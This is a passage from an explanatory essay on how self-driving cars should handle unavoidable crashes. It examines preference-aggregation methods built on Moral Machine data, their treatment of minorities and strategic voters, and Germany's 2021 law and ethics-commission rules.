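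The researchers also reported unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had set a slider for each factor after finishing their scenarios, with the middle meaning equal treatment. The most common position was the middle for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, where users still wanted to save the young. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's own preference, which may have influenced where users left it, but the results were similar among users who had moved it.

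Social status is the most revealing case because users favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but then asked for equal treatment on the sliders. A system trained on the scenarios would act on a bias that many of its voters reject. The evidence supports leaving out both sex and status. Age is harder because the two methods disagree and the public may actually want cars to spare children.

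Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the choice of features is contentious. A designer could give every human character the same weight after the averaging, which would remove the effects of age, sex and status together. But someone has to decide whether to do that, and the votes can't settle it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, make the same point about race, which the Moral Machine left out. Leaving it out hides a real prejudice if the aim is to record a culture's values, and if the aim is to be ethical, the designers have judged one preference unacceptable without judging the others.

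### From what people prefer to what is right

Kim and colleagues' main objection, which is more general, is that designers often commit the naturalistic fallacy of inferring what ought to be done from what people do or believe. Most people cheat a little, but this doesn't make cheating right. Kim and colleagues reject filling the gap with a rule that machines ought to follow people's observed preferences, because whole societies have approved of slavery. They also don't think the highest average score is the greatest good in the utilitarian sense, since a preference may express prejudice and not anyone's happiness.

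In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris attacks the idea of finding out what public morality is and programming cars to follow it. This criticism is unfair to Awad and colleagues, who write that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy. It fits the voting system better. Noothigattu and colleagues call the system's decisions "credible", not ethical, and hope that designers will gradually add legal and ethical principles that override the vote. But who dies would still depend on voters' averaged preferences in any case those principles don't cover.

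The best defence is probably political. When people disagree about a policy that binds them all, there is a good case for giving each of them an equal say, even though the majority is sometimes wrong. This premise is moral, so it avoids the fallacy, but it justifies a fair procedure, not the correctness of any result. By that standard, the Moral Machine was not a fair vote. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that the site's original purpose was to understand how people decide and that the idea of automating decisions came later, so its users had no reason to think they were voting on a policy.

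Members of the Moral Machine team take a more modest position in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. They think the data should inform policymakers and don't want engineers to code the answers into cars. Policymakers might use the data to break a tie when experts disagree or to prepare an explanation when they overrule the public. This position is much easier to defend, but it gives up what made the voting system attractive, since policymakers would again have to decide.

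### Who should have a vote

Noothigattu and colleagues' method gives an equal say to everyone whose answers it includes, but it doesn't determine whose answers to include. An electorate of car owners could easily produce a different policy from one made up of residents or of everyone at risk.

Suppose car owners in a city give a pedestrian an average weight of 0.5 and a passenger 0.8, while other residents give a pedestrian 0.8 and a passenger 0.4. If only owners vote, a car that must kill one or the other saves its passenger. If all residents vote and 40 per cent of them are owners, the average weights are 0.68 for the pedestrian and 0.56 for the passenger, so the car saves the pedestrian.

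Owners have the weakest claim to decide alone whom the car hits, because the pedestrians at risk have at least as much at stake.

Residents are a practical and more defensible electorate. The Moral Machine team suggests that local governments survey representative samples of their constituents. Local surveys would also reflect differences between countries better than a worldwide average. A car would then change its policy when it crossed a border, for instance from France in the Southern cluster to Germany in the Western one, as cars already must with speed limits. People on a street could expect every car there to follow the same rule.

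Residence still only approximates risk. Commuters and tourists walk on streets where they have no vote, and children are at risk but too young to take part in most surveys. A survey could recruit people on the street as well as from the register of residents, and ask parents to answer for their children. An equal vote for everyone who regularly uses the roads, whether or not they own a car, seems the best compromise. Weighting votes by risk would give more say to people who face more of it, such as a courier who cycles 40 hours a week, but exposure is hard to measure, and people would get a larger vote for travelling more, including by car.

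### The Ethical Decision Head

More recent work uses a technique chatbot developers rely on, in which people compare pairs of outputs and a neural network learns to predict which one they will prefer. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies this technique to unavoidable crashes. Its software takes over from the ordinary driving policy when braking can't prevent a collision, and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

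Two college students or people of similar background, neither of whom had studied moral philosophy, looked at pairs of actions and picked the more ethical one. A reward model, which is a neural network that gives each action a score R, learned from these choices by assuming that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The driving policy then learned by trial and error to choose actions with high rewards. The learned score made up 70 per cent of the reward, and a fixed term for basic safety made up the rest.

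The system pools all the raters' comparisons. If they choose A over B in three out of four similar comparisons, the best-fitting difference in score is log 3, or about 1.1. If they split evenly, it is zero. The system has no separate vector for each person and no explicit voting rule, so a rater who makes twice as many comparisons has about twice the influence. The model also can't distinguish two people who firmly disagree from two who are unsure.

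Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 of them for testing. The policy trained with human feedback chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians in 17 of the 40 test cases (42.5 per cent). When they instead trained the policy directly on a reward they had designed, it chose that action 90.3 per cent of the time. Swerving left was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios, so a policy of always swerving left would have done better than the one trained with human feedback.

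The researchers give only weak evidence for their conclusion, though it may be right, that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives and that the policy faithfully learned human ethics as people practise it. The policy trained on human feedback never swerved left, and a preference for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why it would avoid one direction. The target also counted only pedestrians, so sacrificing the passenger to save them should usually have been correct. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned accidental patterns in the raters' choices, which is hard to reconcile with faithful learning. Their accuracy figures compare the policy with the rule about pedestrians, not with what the two raters wanted, so they can't show which explanation is right.

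## How averaged preferences treat minorities and strategic answers

The voting system built on the Moral Machine averages everyone's preference vectors. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show that averaging can give a minority less influence than its share of the voters, or none if both sides exaggerate their preferences.

### A majority and a minority

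Their model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same preference vector. The minority is a share α of the population, where α is less than half. The car follows a weighted average:

average = (1 − α) × majority's vector + α × minority's vector

Only the direction of this average affects the car's choices, because doubling every weight would leave them unchanged. Both groups' vectors have length 1, so neither group gains influence by having larger weights.

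The angle between the two vectors measures how much the groups disagree. The model assumes that the differences between the car's options are equally likely to point in any direction. Groups whose vectors are 90 degrees apart then disagree about half of all choices, and groups 180 degrees apart disagree about all of them. In the same way, the angle between the average and the majority's vector determines how often the car goes against the majority, which is how often the minority wins a dispute. This gives

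minority's share of disputes = angle between average and majority ÷ angle between the two groups

Suppose a car scores each manoeuvre on its speed and on the room it gives cyclists. Seventy per cent of people care only about speed, so their vector is (1, 0), and 30 per cent care only about room, so theirs is (0, 1). These vectors are 90 degrees apart. The average is (0.7, 0.3), which lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26 per cent, of disputes. The car chooses the roomier of two manoeuvres only if its advantage in room is more than 2.3 times the other's advantage in speed.

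Now suppose the minority also dislikes speed, and its vector is (−0.87, 0.5), 150 degrees from the majority's. The average is (0.44, 0.15), only 18.8 degrees from the majority's vector, so the minority wins about 12.5 per cent of disputes.

The minority does worse in the second example because most of its vector points directly against the majority's. This opposing part reduces the average's weight on speed from 0.7 to 0.44 but can't make it negative. The part that adds weight to room is only half as large as in the first example. If the groups were exact opposites, the average would point the same way as the majority's vector, and the minority would win no disagreements.

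Even at 90 degrees, the minority gets less than 30 per cent because averaging moves 30 per cent of the way along the straight line between the tips of the two vectors. A step near the end of that line covers a smaller angle, measured from the origin, than an equal step near the middle.

This may matter little for the Moral Machine's own data. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) compared 137 vectors fitted to Moral Machine users' answers and found them 21 degrees apart on average and at most 54. At 54 degrees, a truthful 30 per cent minority still wins about 29 per cent of disputes. But these vectors probably represent whole countries, which would hide most of the disagreement between individuals.

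### What happens when groups exaggerate

Feffer and colleagues then let each group report any vector of length 1. The minority can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is 25.4 degrees for a 30 per cent minority. In the 150-degree example, it reaches this limit by pretending to dislike speed less than it does and reporting a vector 115 degrees from the majority's. This raises the share of disputes it wins from 12.5 to 17 per cent, because more of its vector goes towards turning the average.

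The majority can do much better by misreporting its preferences. In the 90-degree example, the minority's vector adds 0.3 to the weight on room. The majority can cancel this by reporting (0.90, −0.43), as if it objected to giving cyclists room. Seventy per cent of that vector is (0.63, −0.3), so the average becomes (0.63, 0) and only speed has any weight. The majority can always do this, because the minority can shift the average by at most 0.3 at right angles to the majority's true preference. The majority can shift it by 0.7, which is enough to cancel the minority's effect and still move the average in the direction it wants.

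An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither group could gain by changing its report while the other group's report stayed the same. If the average differed from the majority's true vector, the majority could change its report and get exactly what it wanted, so the outcome would not be stable. The majority therefore wins all the disputes in every stable outcome.

A stable outcome exists only if the groups' true vectors are less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)) apart, which is about 155 degrees for a 30 per cent minority. Above that angle, the minority can get around the majority's attempt to cancel its pull. Suppose the true vectors are 170 degrees apart and the majority leans 25 degrees to one side to cancel that pull. If the minority then starts pulling towards the same side, the average turns 51 degrees away from the majority's true vector, and the car makes the minority's preferred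 choice in 23 per cent of all choices instead of 6 per cent. The majority responds by leaning the other way, the minority switches back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

| Minority's share of population | Disputes won at 90° if all are truthful | Disputes won at 150° if all are truthful | Stable outcome exists below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 174° |
| 30% | 26% | 12.5% | 155° |
| 45% | 44% | 36% | 125° |

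Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group don't need to conspire to misreport their preferences, because they all want the same thing and need to know only the direction of the average and the size of each group. But one person among a million barely moves the average, so they have little reason to work out the best lie. A campaign that tells its supporters how to answer seems a more realistic danger.

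### Which results need two groups

The majority can impose its view only if people with more than half the total weight want the same thing. If there are three equal groups, any two can together outweigh the third.

The minority's unfairly small share also depends on the majority being united. Suppose the 70 per cent who favour speed split into two halves, whose vectors lie 60 degrees to either side of (1, 0). The halves partly cancel out, so their combined pull towards speed falls from 0.7 to 0.35. A united 30 per cent minority that cares only about room now turns the average 41 degrees away from (1, 0), and wins about 45 per cent of its disputes with the majority's average view. Variation within a group can therefore give a cohesive minority more than its share, though Feffer and colleagues fairly warn that the problems they identify don't simply disappear when opinions vary.

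Anyone who can shift an average has a reason to overstate their view, however many groups there are. The real voting system may be even easier to exploit than the model, because people who answer very consistently get longer vectors and so more influence.

### Other ways to combine the vectors

Baharav and colleagues replace the ordinary average with the angular mean, the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's vectors. With two groups, if the minority's share is α, the angular mean lies a fraction α of the angle from the majority's vector to the minority's. A truthful 30 per cent minority therefore wins 30 per cent of disputes, whatever the angle between the two vectors. They also prove, under the same assumption about how the options vary, that with any number of groups the car agrees with each group on at least a share of all choices equal to the group's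 share of the population.

For a minority, this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because choices that nobody disputes count towards it. A car that tossed a coin would agree with every group half the time. When the researchers kept only the two Moral Machine features that divided voters most, the worst-treated voter agreed with the ordinary average in about 0.3 per cent of comparisons and with the angular mean in about 1.4 per cent. The second figure meets the guarantee of 1/137, or about 0.7 per cent, but a voter who agreed with the policy so rarely would hardly feel represented.

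The angular mean can also produce a strange compromise. Suppose 70 per cent of people want a faster car, 30 per cent want a slower one, and nobody cares about room for cyclists. The angular mean then lies 54 degrees from the majority's vector and gives room a larger weight (0.81) than speed (0.59). Whether the car favours more room or less is arbitrary. Each side gets its share of decisions only because room, which neither side cares about, settles many of them. A group can gain by lying here too. In the 90-degree example, the minority could double the share of disputes it wins, to about 60 per cent, by reporting nearly the opposite of the majority's view, if the majority stayed truthful.

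Another option is to take the median of each feature separately. If people judge a policy by its distance from their favourite, no individual can gain by lying. But in the two-group model the median of every feature is the majority's value, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues suggest this might be considered worse than averaging.

Groups can still manipulate these medians. In the earlier example with two scales, Ann's favourite policy was (0, 10), Ben's was (10, 0) and Carla's was (0, 0), so the medians gave (0, 0). If Ann reports (1, 10) and Ben reports (10, 1), the medians become (1, 1), which Ann and Ben both prefer to (0, 0).

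Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one voter picked by lot, gives nobody a reason to lie. It is also proportional, since a 30 per cent minority has a 30 per cent chance of deciding. If the draw happens once for the whole fleet, one voter's preferences govern every car for years. A new draw for each crash would let the minority win close to 30 per cent of disputes over time, but nobody could predict what a car would do, and a few victims would die because the draw picked someone with extreme views.

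A random dictatorship can also miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Suppose 70% of people are in one group and 30% in another, and each group values its own favourite policy at 100, the other group's at 0 and a compromise at 80. The random draw is worth 70 on average to a member of the majority and 30 to a member of the minority, so both would prefer the compromise. Feffer and colleagues cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who doubted that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions", and they think the ethics of self-driving cars may be such a decision. A random draw among policies that are all widely acceptable would be easier to defend.

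### Taking turns

In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) aim for proportionality without relying on chance. In each round, voters say which options they approve of. If 51 per cent always agree, ordinary majority voting gives them every decision. The researchers instead want a group with 30 per cent of the voters to get about 30 per cent of the decisions.

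Suppose ten people vote in ten rounds, and seven of them always disagree with the other three. The Sequential Phragmén rule gives each decision a "load" of 1, which it divides among the people who approve of it. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest individual load as low as possible. A win for the majority adds 1/7 to the load of each of its members, and a win for the minority adds 1/3. The majority wins the first two rounds. A third win would raise its members' loads to 3/7, which is more than 1/3, so the minority wins the third round. After ten rounds, the majority has won seven times and the minority three.

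The other two rules in the paper require information about the future. The Method of Equal Shares gives everyone an equal budget to spend on decisions, and the number of rounds must be known in advance. In the example, the majority would win the first seven rounds, use up its budget and lose the last three. Proportional Approval Voting requires everyone's views on every round in advance. Nobody can know in advance how many crashes a fleet will face or what they will be like, so only Sequential Phragmén could decide them as they happen. But its guarantee is the weakest in one respect. If a group always agrees, at least one member will approve of each decision in the group's share, but this can be a different member each time.

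Chandak and colleagues tested these rules on the Moral Machine data by letting a model of each country's preferences vote on new cases. The results were much fairer to the countries than the decisions of a single model trained on everyone's answers, unless the countries had very similar preferences.

This fairness between voters is unfair to the people in the crash. Under Sequential Phragmén, a pedestrian in the third crash might die because the majority had won the first two, although an identical pedestrian in the first crash survived. The order of earlier crashes doesn't justify that death. Taking turns works well when the same people face many small decisions and a later gain can make up for an earlier loss, as with a charity that distributes food, but a later decision can't compensate someone who was killed in a crash.

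In everyday driving, the stakes in each decision are lower, but predictability matters more. In the merging game, drivers avoided delays because they all knew who would yield. If a car yielded in seven merges out of ten according to a tally that other drivers couldn't see, those drivers would have to guess each time whether it would yield. Cyclists would have the same problem if a car's passing distance depended on whose turn it was.

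These rules would be better used to divide up the contents of a single, fixed policy. Chandak and colleagues suggest something similar for coalition governments, whose parties must agree on a programme covering many issues. A public body could list 20 disputed driving settings, such as passing distance and the smallest gap for a left turn, and use Proportional Approval Voting to choose them all at once. A 30 per cent minority that always agreed would get about six of them, and every car would then behave the same way every day. However, the settings vary in importance, so six minor ones would not be a fair share. They also interact, since a short following distance is more dangerous at high speed, so the resulting policy would need testing as a whole.

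### Voting on whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids the problem of separate votes by having people rank complete policies. Its model consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. For a car, a situation might be a cyclist ahead with a lorry approaching, and the actions might be to pass or to wait. Each person has a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation. A policy's value to that person is the average reward it earns them in the long run.

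Adding up everyone's rewards would let people with larger numbers dominate. Doubling all of someone's rewards doesn't change which policy they like best, so nobody can tell from their behaviour which scale is right. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use only each person's ranking. Because there are infinitely many policies, they treat each one as a point in a geometric space, with coordinates for how often the car takes each action in each situation. A person's rank for a policy is the proportion of that space, by volume, that they consider worse.

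In a simple invented example, a car repeatedly faces the same choice of whether to wait behind a cyclist, and its policy is the share of times it waits. Seventy per cent of people want it never to wait, and 30 per cent want it always to wait. The paper's rules produce very different policies from these preferences.

| Rule | How it chooses | How often the car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Highest total rank | Never |
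| Proportional veto core | Each group can veto a share of policies equal to its share of people | 30% |
| Maximum quantile fairness | Makes the lowest rank anyone gives the policy as high as possible | 50% |

The Borda count gives the majority everything. Maximum quantile fairness does not depend on the size of the groups, so the car would still wait half the time if only one person in a million wanted it to. The veto core is proportional, and Alamdari and colleagues note that at least one policy always remains after the vetoes. They also prove that every person always ranks some common policy above at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of all policies.

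The researchers tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time, with people who disagree about which warehouses matter. Maximising total reward almost ignored one person, while maximum quantile fairness gave the most equal results. The simulation had only 243 situations and 10 people. The researchers say the method needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people and situations, and real traffic is far more varied. A regulator could still use the idea by testing a few dozen complete driving policies in simulation and ranking them with models of people's preferences.

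In the example, a car that waits 30 per cent of the time acts at random, so it is as hard to predict as one that takes turns. When a policy covers many situations, it can act consistently in each, for instance by always waiting on narrow roads and always passing on wide ones, but the method doesn't require this.

The result also depends on how engineers divide the world into situations, even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose they split the cyclist case into two equally common versions, by day and by night, and people feel the same about both. Most of the policy space now consists of mixed policies, and the veto core moves from waiting 30 per cent of the time to waiting about 39 per cent. With ten versions, it waits about 45 per cent of the time.

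Alamdari and colleagues expect that strategic voting can't be ruled out here either, in line with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. They argue that voting strategically would be difficult if software learned each person's rewards by watching them act, since a cheat would have to behave in just the right misleading way. For cars, the software would have to learn from people's driving, which leaves out children and everyone else who doesn't drive.

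### Where to draw the line

All these methods try to find one policy. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026) instead asks which options society should allow, and leaves the final choice to someone else. Each person ranks the options and says which ones they find acceptable. The paper gives three reasons to block an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

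Their preferred rule for the first two reasons is the approval-weighted veto core. A group can block a policy that all its members find unacceptable if

group's size ÷ number of people who accept the policy > 1 − share of policies the whole group prefers to it

Suppose 100 residents consider ten driving policies, and 30 of them reject a policy that the other 70 accept. Since 30/70 is 0.43, the 30 can block it if they all prefer more than 57 per cent of the policies to it, which means at least six of the ten. If only ten people reject it, they can block it only if they all rank it last. A policy that more than half of the residents reject is always blocked. The rule therefore protects small groups from what they most object to without letting them veto everything they mildly dislike. To address the third reason, Dong and colleagues add a step based on pairwise majorities. If any policies are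 accepted by everyone, this step removes all the others.

The researchers tried this on the Moral Machine data, with 137 countries as the voters and 100 randomly generated policies in each of 60 trials. In every trial, at least one policy was acceptable to all the countries. But nobody had asked people in those countries what they would accept, so the researchers inferred it, for example by assuming that a country accepts the 20 per cent of policies that suit it best. The countries' vectors were also similar enough to make a common policy fairly easy to find.

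For cars, such a vote could set limits on passing distances or on how much extra weight a car gives its own passengers. Legislators, manufacturers or passengers would then choose within those limits, and cars would stay predictable if the final choice were a single policy. This seems the most promising of the proposals, because people can more easily say what they couldn't tolerate than rank every possible policy, and because it protects a minority in every crash instead of following its preferences in only some.

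The rule can also eliminate every policy, for example if the 70 per cent accept only policies under which the car waits less than a fifth of the time and the 30 per cent accept only those under which it waits more than four fifths. The car would still have to do something, so the law would need a fallback. The researchers also assume that people answer truthfully. A group that wanted a stronger veto could claim to find more policies unacceptable than it really does.

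### Separate agreements for separate groups

When people disagree this much, they could form several agreements instead of one. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each person states their values and how far they are willing to concede. The software links people whose views are close enough, moves them gradually towards each other, and cuts a link if the gap is larger than either person will tolerate. In a test with 876 people's views on energy policy in a Dutch municipality, a moderate limit on concessions produced eight groups, and one group's favourite policy was another's least favourite. The researchers chose the limits themselves, so the number of groups is weak evidence of how far the participants would have compromised.

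Members of each group were happier with their own agreement than with a single one for everybody. Separate agreements would suit gentler braking or other settings that affect only the people in the car. They work much less well for passing distances, because a cyclist shares the road with cars from all eight groups and has agreed to the terms of at most one. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if each area is dominated by one group. Towns could do the same with driving policies, but everyone on the same street would still need a common rule.

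## Germany's rules: what the law takes out of the choice

Germany already has common rules for driverless cars when harm is unavoidable, and it did not reach them by combining people's preferences. In 2016 the federal transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed an ethics commission to propose guidelines for automated driving. Parliament wrote some of the commission's guidelines into law in 2021.

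### Fourteen experts and twenty rules

Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, chaired the 14-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The other members included professors of law and philosophy, a Catholic bishop, the head of the national consumer federation, the president of the motoring club ADAC, and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Thirteen of the 14 were men, and none came from an organisation for cyclists or pedestrians. The commission held five full meetings and a separate session with outside experts, and took test drives. Its account of its procedure includes no public consultation. The work took ten months, according to *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview by the Technical University of Munich (TUM) with Christoph Lütge, a commission member from the university.

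Most of the commission's 20 rules concern matters such as liability and data. On safety, the commission wanted cars to drive defensively so that dilemmas seldom arise, and it wanted governments to license them only if they cause less harm than human drivers. If harm is unavoidable, the car must damage property or hurt animals rather than injure people. The members could think of exceptions, such as hitting a tanker and causing an oil spill, but they preferred a simple rule that engineers could already implement.

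Rule 9 deals with choices between people and has four parts:

- The car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Programmers must not trade some victims' lives for others', which the commission calls offsetting.
- "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

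The ban on offsetting seems to contradict the permission to reduce injuries. The commission's explanation starts from a 2006 constitutional court judgment that struck down a law letting the air force shoot down hijacked passenger planes. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The commission thought a programmer's position was different, since nobody knows who the victims will be when the programmer writes the software. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. Minimising the number of victims could therefore be justifiable if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

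Taken literally, that condition is very demanding. In Gogoll and Müller's model, a harm-minimising rule reduces the expected number of deaths but makes death certain for someone who always travels alone, so it does not meet the commission's condition. Better brakes would come much closer to meeting it.

The commission also refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. But it left room for an exception: if several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many the car can save, it might be reasonable to choose the action that kills the fewest. A car heading for two people on the road would not be allowed to swerve onto the pavement and kill one person there. If all three were on the road and the car was bound to hit either one or two of them, it might be allowed to aim for the one. The members did not agree on this exception and called for more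 research, which leaves open the most important question for a mandatory ethics setting.

They were also vague about passengers. They thought nobody should have a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, but also that people involved in the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't. In the tunnel problem, where a car must hit either the wall or a child on the road, the answer depends on whether the child counts as involved, and Rule 9 doesn't define this. Hübner and White give two definitions of an uninvolved person, and the choice between them can matter a lot.

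The commission was uneasy about anyone deciding such cases in advance. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over the cliff. A human driver would choose whether to risk their own life. If a programmer chooses instead, someone else has made the decision for the driver, even if it is the right one. The commission saw a danger of the state "acting in a very paternalistic manner" by prescribing the correct ethical choice. Bracanović, who opposes all ethics settings, cites this warning to argue against a mandatory setting.

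The warning could equally support a personal ethics setting, but only a narrow one, since rule 9 would stop passengers from choosing victims by age or sacrificing bystanders. The commission was more permissive about people who take over the driving. It described a more aggressive driving style as an objectively unreasonable choice that free people may still make, and denied that safety must always come before freedom. This defence overlooks the danger that aggressive drivers pose to others.

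### What parliament put into law

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act took effect on 28 July 2021. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021), it lets vehicles drive without a human driver in areas the authorities have approved. A technical supervisor, who need not be in the vehicle, can switch off the system or authorise a manoeuvre. The government's explanatory memorandum gives shuttle buses and goods vehicles as examples. It also states that the rules on unavoidable harm take account of the commission's findings.

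The Act inserted those rules into the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). A driverless vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one thing or another, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. If danger to human life is unavoidable, the system "must not provide for any further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (Library of Congress translation).

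The law requires a car to put people before property and animals, and forbids it to choose between people by their personal characteristics. But parliament left out two other parts of rule 9, the ban on offsetting and the protection of uninvolved people. The number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic, so the wording doesn't prevent a car from sparing two people instead of one. A manufacturer that wanted to program this would still have to consider the constitution, and the 2006 judgment gives it reason to be cautious. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair conclude in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024) that German regulation of these dilemmas remains ambiguous.

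The ban on personal characteristics also restricts cars that try only to minimise deaths. Older people are more likely to die from an impact at a given speed. In Tefft's American data, a 70-year-old pedestrian hit at 25 mph faced about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians, and the young one would have a 20 per cent chance of dying if hit and the old one a 50 per cent chance. A car minimising deaths would steer towards the young pedestrian, whereas most Moral Machine users would have steered towards the old one. German law forbids the car from making either choice because of age. Treating the two alike, by making the car equally likely to hit either, raises the expected number of deaths from the minimum of 0.2 to 0.35.

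The rule applies only to driverless vehicles. The Road Traffic Act has separate provisions for systems that let drivers look away but require them to take over when asked, and those provisions include no rule about unavoidable harm.

### Could an owner choose a setting?

Neither the statute nor the commission's rules expressly mention a personal ethics setting. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), an ordinance, comes closest. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of other road users or uninvolved people, it must not treat protecting those others as less important than protecting its occupants.

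This rules out a selfish setting. Contissa and colleagues' knob puts a weight of x on the passenger's life and 1 − x on a stranger's. Any x above 0.5, even a modest preference for the passenger such as 0.6, appears to be illegal in these cases.

It is less clear whether the law allows an altruistic setting, which puts people outside the car ahead of its occupants. The ordinance does not expressly forbid this, but it requires the car to give the highest priority to the safety of everyone, including occupants, and a court could read that as requiring equal treatment. If one occupant volunteered for this setting, the commission's objection to compulsory self-sacrifice would apply only to fellow passengers who hadn't.

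Even with equal weights, a car that must kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian faces a tie. If the manufacturer always broke such ties in the passenger's favour, the pedestrian would always die, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinance. A random choice or a rule of braking in a straight line would be easier to defend, though the ordinance specifies neither.

An owner who wanted to add a setting later would also need permission from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which has to approve any change to a vehicle it has licensed. The authority must withdraw the licence if an unapproved change means the vehicle no longer meets the requirements. A manufacturer could instead apply to license a car with the setting built in, and the authority can demand access to the software and algorithms. The authority would probably have little reason to object to gentler braking or a longer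 following distance. A profile that exceeded the speed limit, as some of Tesla's apparently do, would fail because a driverless car must obey traffic law by itself.

Parliament had in mind vehicles such as shuttle buses, whose owners have a weak claim to choose anyway. The owner is usually a company, which faces no physical danger in a crash. Millar's argument that passengers should make their own end-of-life decisions doesn't give that company the right to make them for its customers.

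### Where the law overrides popular preference

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair list how strongly Moral Machine users favoured one kind of character over another, measured as the difference in how often users spared each. The table shows these figures beside the German rules.

| Preference of Moral Machine users | Strength (percentage points) | German rules for driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 58 | Required |
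| More lives over fewer | 51 | Unclear |
| Young over old | 49 | Forbidden |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 35 | Unclear |
| High social status over low | 35 | Forbidden |
| Fit people over unfit people | 16 | Forbidden |
| Women over men | 12 | Forbidden |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 10 | Pedestrians must not rank lower |

The law therefore overrides four of these preferences. But it may conflict less with public opinion than the table suggests, because the Moral Machine forced users to choose a victim. When Bigman and Gray let people ask for equal treatment, 77 per cent wanted the car to treat children and elderly people alike, and 22 per cent wanted it to save the children. When the wording made clear that somebody would still die, 61 per cent wanted equal treatment. Moral Machine users who could later adjust their answers on sliders still favoured the young, but Paulo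 and colleagues suspect that some didn't want to contradict their earlier choices.

With the clearer wording, 82 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted the car to save more lives, and only 18 per cent wanted it to ignore the numbers. The most serious disagreement between the commission and the public therefore seems to be about offsetting, not about age or sex. Parliament did not put the commission's view on this into the statute.

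The best argument for overriding a majority is that some protections are worth having only if other people can't vote them away. If cars spared people of high status, a homeless person would be less safe on every street, and a larger majority would not make this any fairer to them. A constitutional right protects people however small their group is, while methods that average preferences offer little help because a small group can lose nearly every dispute.

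This argument is stronger for sex and status than for age. People who live long enough are young and later old, so a rule that spared the young could apply to everyone in turn. Suppose a car must hit a 10-year-old with 70 years left to live or a 70-year-old with 15. Sparing the child saves 55 more years of life, and someone thinking about their whole life in advance might well prefer that rule. But people who were already 70 when the rule began would be disadvantaged by it without having benefited from it when they were young. A total ban is also simpler to enforce and doesn't require cars to estimate people's ages.

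The main objection to Germany's approach is that a few people made the decision for everyone. The minister picked the commission's members, two of whom worked for carmakers, and no organisation for the people most exposed to cars had a seat. The members' expertise doesn't give them special authority on a question on which experts also disagree. One reply is that the commission only gave advice. An elected parliament passed the Act, and the ordinance needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states. Voters can elect a parliament that would change either, although no ordinary majority can remove the constitution's protection of human dignity.

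Rights justify a short list of prohibitions more convincingly than a complete driving policy. For example, they are a good reason to forbid a car from comparing the incomes of people it might hit, but they don't determine how many seconds a passenger should wait to make a cyclist slightly safer.

### Everyday risk after the prohibitions

German law regulates everyday driving mostly through specific limits. Drivers must leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. When a driverless car has to give way, the ordinance requires it to stay more than three seconds from a collision with the road user who has priority, unless the manufacturer can justify a smaller margin. An approaching car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in that time. Limits like these rule out the most aggressive driving profiles but still leave many choices.

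Under the ordinance, the car must also detect the people, animals and objects around it, predict how they will move, weigh the risks to everything affected, and choose a suitable manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, to avoid collisions. The ordinance specifies some technical details, including the assumption that other vehicles can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, but it has no formula for comparing a small risk to one person with a larger risk to another.

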